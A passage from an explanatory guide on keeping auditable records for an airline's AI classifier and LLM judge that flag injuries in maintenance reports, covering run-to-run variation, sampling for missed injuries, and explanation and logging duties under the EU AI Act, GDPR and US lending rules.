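| Prompt | The full text as sent, including the report's header |
| Rubric | Version 6, in full, with the clause "Apply the injury label only if someone was harmed" |
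| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, at most 300 tokens, no random seed available |
| Raw output | "Equipment fault. Nobody was hurt.", plus the reasoning text or a note that the provider withheld it |
| Cited passage | "no injury" |
| Checks run | No injury label in 20 of 20 repeats; injury label applied after deleting "no" |
| Reviewer's screen | The report, the verdict and the cited passage |
| Reviewer's decision | Accepted the verdict, 15 seconds after opening the report |
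| Reviewer's reason | "Technician wrote 'no injury', and nothing else suggests harm." |

The prompt entry has to be the exact text the software sent. If the report's header contained the chief inspector's opinion, a stored template with a blank for the report would not show an auditor that possible influence. The record needs the rubric's full text as well as its version number, because people edit files and forget to change the number. The raw output should include any reasoning text as well as the final reply.

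The checks are the evidence tests described earlier. The record should include their results because the airline may not be able to run the tests later.

Both records end with the reviewer's part, which organisations easily reduce to a name and a click. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the organisation may need to show what the clinician saw, including the confidence score and the context available, and which version of the model produced the recommendation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and model versions do not capture. One of the airline's reviewers may click "accept" after reading the report, and another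 without looking at it. Decision times and a reason in each reviewer's own words help to distinguish the two cases but do not prove who read the report.

### Why a second run can give a different verdict

A stored logistic regression gives the same score every time. An LLM judge might not, even with the same prompt and the same settings.

The obvious cause is sampling. At a temperature above 0, the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. In the earlier example, the judge had a 0.13 probability of including "injury" in its list of labels, so with sampling, about one run in eight would apply that label. It is easy to miss this with only a few repeats. The probability that no run applies the label is 0.87⁵, or about 50%, for five runs and 6% for 20 runs. Twenty repeats for every report would be excessive, but the airline could run them for disputed decisions and for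 a random sample of the rest.

Even at temperature 0, where the model takes the most probable token at each step, runs on the same input can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks. Later tokens depend on that choice, so a small difference early in a chain of thought can change the verdict.

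The airline should therefore record how many repeats agreed for each report, because an average over all reports would hide the unstable ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) makes the same point about evaluations of AI systems, where averaging over runs hides the individual items that caused the instability.

Larger changes come from the provider. A general model name may refer to one version in March and another in May, so the record needs the exact version. Eventually the provider withdraws that version. The airline can then still compare the quoted passage with the report, and the verdict with the rubric, but it can't run the judge again. If the mechanic asks whether the flag would have disappeared without the inspector's remark, nobody can find out, because a test on a newer model shows only how that model behaves.

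Providers usually give some notice before withdrawing a model version. In that time, the airline could run the planned checks on every decision still open to appeal, then give the old and new versions the same few hundred reports and have inspectors examine the cases where they disagree. It also needs to rebuild its thresholds and calibration tables for the new version. An airline that must be able to rerun decisions for years would do better with an open-weight model, because it can store both the weights and the software that runs them.

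### Finding the injuries that nobody flagged

Many organisations keep full records only of the cases a person reviewed, usually the flagged ones. Those records are good evidence about false alarms, since reviewers remove the flags that were wrong, but they contain nothing about misses. In the calibration example, a threshold of 0.50 flagged 100 of 1,000 reports, and 50 of those described a real injury. The records of those 100 would look the same whether the other 900 reports contained no injuries or the 66 they did contain.

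The remedy is to draw unflagged reports at random and have inspectors read them. Suppose they read 200 and find no injury. If a share p of all unflagged reports describe one, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. For p = 3% this is about 0.2%, so a miss rate that high is hard to believe. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

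The airline can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of its unflagged reports describe an injury. For a sample of n reports with no misses, this limit is approximately 3/n. If the inspectors had found one miss, the limit would have been just under 2.4%.

Despite this result, the system could still be missing about one injury in five. Suppose the airline receives 10,000 reports a year, flags 1,000 and confirms 500 injuries among them. A miss rate of 1.49% in the other 9,000 would mean 134 missed injuries, or 21% of all the injuries in the reports. With 600 clean reports instead of 200, the limit would fall to 0.5%, or about 45 missed injuries, 8% of the total.

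A general sample also reveals little about small groups. If the night shift at one base writes 4% of the reports, a sample of 200 will contain about eight of them. Even if those eight show no misses, the group's miss rate could still be as high as 31%, so checking a suspected fault in that group requires a separate sample.

Inspectors find more misses per hour if they concentrate on reports just below the threshold, but the airline must then record how it chose the reports. With the threshold at 0.30, the earlier table has 120 unflagged reports with scores from 0.1 to 0.3, of which 15% describe an injury, and 700 with lower scores, of which 4% do. If inspectors read 100 from each group, they will find about 15 misses in the first and 4 in the second. Pooling the two samples overstates the miss rate at 9.5%, whereas weighting each group by its size gives 46 of 820, or 5.6%.

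The inspectors shouldn't know what the system decided, since reviewers tend to agree with the software. Mixing in some flagged reports and hiding all the labels would help conceal the decisions. A second model is a poor substitute for the inspectors, because different systems often make the same mistakes. Even good inspectors can find only the injuries that the reports mention.

Auditors who compare bases or years by counting the judge's stored verdicts, without using the inspectors, may find differences that don't exist. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on raw LLM scores gave false positives more often than they should. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest where the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, which is the usual reason for trusting it. This is probably because a very consistent judge makes its own small bias look like a real effect.

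Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, which combines the judge's verdicts on all cases with human labels on a few. In its basic form, the calculation for an average is:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge finds injuries in 8% of all reports. In a random sample, the judge finds them in 9% and the inspectors find them in 11%. Adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the 8% gives a corrected rate of 10%. The sample must come from all the reports, both flagged and unflagged. Arawjo's software reports no result with fewer than 15 human labels, and the confidence interval will still be wide with many more labels.

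### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, concern high-risk systems. These are AI systems used in certain regulated products, listed in Annex I, or for certain purposes, such as credit scoring, listed in Annex III. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

*Article 12* of the Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The provider decides which fields achieve this, so a list of scores and thresholds might be enough for one system but not another.

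Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, has a minimum list of what must be recorded: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the list requires input data only for matches, an auditor could use the record to check for false matches but not to find people the system failed to recognise.

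The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to interpret the output and the logs. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article prescribes a form of explanation such as highlights, SHAP values or a written reason.

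The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that uses it, to appoint competent overseers with the authority to act. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

None of these four articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the EU published on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model behind a judge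 would count as a significant design change.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses listed in Annex III, but not critical infrastructure, and applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

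The Omnibus doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the other four. On one reading, the right to an explanation has existed since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so a court might find that the right has no practical effect before then. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 requires only that they be "clear and meaningful".

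### A refused phone contract

The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a dispute over a mobile phone contract has clarified what that phrase means.

An Austrian operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. According to the judgment, published by BAILII, a free legal database, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she had not received enough information. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for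 enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had met its duty.

CK went back to court, where a court-appointed expert concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value that each factor had received and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that Dun & Bradstreet should give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. This is close to the classifier's record above, with a sample of other cases added.

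The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025, in case C-203/22. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result.

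If an LLM judge's rationale omits what drove the verdict, it doesn't describe the procedure "actually" applied, however persuasive it is. An organisation that sends out its judge's rationales unchecked is therefore taking a legal risk as well as misleading people. A counterfactual that the airline has tested by rerunning the system is much safer.

The full record remains useful even though the person receives only a short explanation. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The company can comply only if it has stored the information.

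The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so an airline whose reviewers actually make the decisions could argue that the right doesn't apply. Article 86 also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output.

### Refused loans in the United States

American lenders must tell applicants why they refused them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that the notice must give the specific, principal reasons, and that these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender used a credit score from a consumer report, another law requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, according to the circular's text in the Federal Register (2024).

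The CFPB has since archived its page for the circular, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued a new circular on 5 May 2026, making lenders that use machine-learning models fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons.

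A ranked list of reasons is much closer to a feature attribution than to a counterfactual. Therefore, its order can change when the lender retrains the model, and an applicant who acts on the reasons may still be denied the loan.

For each rule, the table gives an example of an explanation that would probably satisfy it. The examples assume that the rule applies to the case and, for the mechanic, that the reviewer left the injury flag in place and opened an inquiry.

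| Rule | Recipient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Airline | "Of reports scored 0.5 to 0.7 for injury, 40% describe one. The model can mistake 'no injury' for an injury." |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewer | The score with its meaning, the highlighted word, and a button to remove the flag |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Mechanic | "Software flagged the report because of the word 'injury'. A reviewer confirmed the flag and opened the inquiry." |
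| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Mechanic | "Without the word 'injury', the software would not have flagged the report." |
| US lending notice | Loan applicant | "Debts too high compared with income. Two late payments in the past year." |

Article 12 is missing because it requires logs rather than explanations.

### Aviation and medical devices

In safety-critical sectors, the AI Act works alongside older laws on product safety, and it reaches aviation and medicine by different routes.

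The Omnibus adds a paragraph to seven articles of the EU's main aviation safety regulation. When the Commission writes detailed rules under those articles for AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include logging, instructions and human oversight. The added paragraphs don't mention the separate section of the Act that requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so the airline's obligations will depend on the detailed aviation rules.

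They will also depend on whether its software is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for efficiency, automation or convenience don't qualify. A classifier that only sends maintenance reports to the right department would probably not meet the definition, but one meant to find hazards before they cause an accident might. Since the provider determines the intended purpose, two airlines could use nearly identical software under different rules. A careful airline would keep the same record in both cases, because a missed hazard is equally dangerous whatever purpose the provider stated.

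AI in medical devices stays under the high-risk rules. The deadline is 2 August 2028, according to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith. The Commission may limit particular requirements where product law already ensures equivalent protection, which saves manufacturers from documenting the same thing twice. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe any changes to the system that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. For a device that relies on a language model, the instructions would be a natural place to state which updates the manufacturer expects and how it will test them.

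### Records that nobody tests

A common objection is that such records turn into paperwork. Staff fill them in and managers show them to an inspector, but nobody ever tries to reconstruct a decision from them. CK's case lends some support to this objection, because Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that contradicted the real assessment and the enforcement authority accepted it as sufficient. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It argues that they need to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

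To solve this, the airline has to use the records rather than add more fields to them. For instance, it could draw 59 at random each quarter and ask someone outside the team to rebuild the decisions. If all 59 attempts succeed, the airline can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the records are unusable. For the classifier, success means getting the same score. For the judge, it means finding the quoted passage in the report, rerunning the stored prompt while the model is still available, and either getting the same verdict or finding a recorded explanation of why it varies.

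This exercise tests only the records. To test the reviewers, the airline could put reports with known wrong labels into the queue and count how many they correct. The planted mistakes should resemble the system's real ones, such as those found in the random sample of unflagged reports, because obvious errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. The airline would also need to correct any planted label the reviewers missed before anyone acted on it.

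How long to keep records is harder to settle. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case more than five years after the first Austrian decision, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had them to explain its decision. But maintenance reports can name injured people, and data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep such information. One compromise is to keep complete records of flagged, appealed and sampled cases for as long as they might be needed in an appeal or accident inquiry. The airline could delete the other reports sooner, provided it draws its random sample first.
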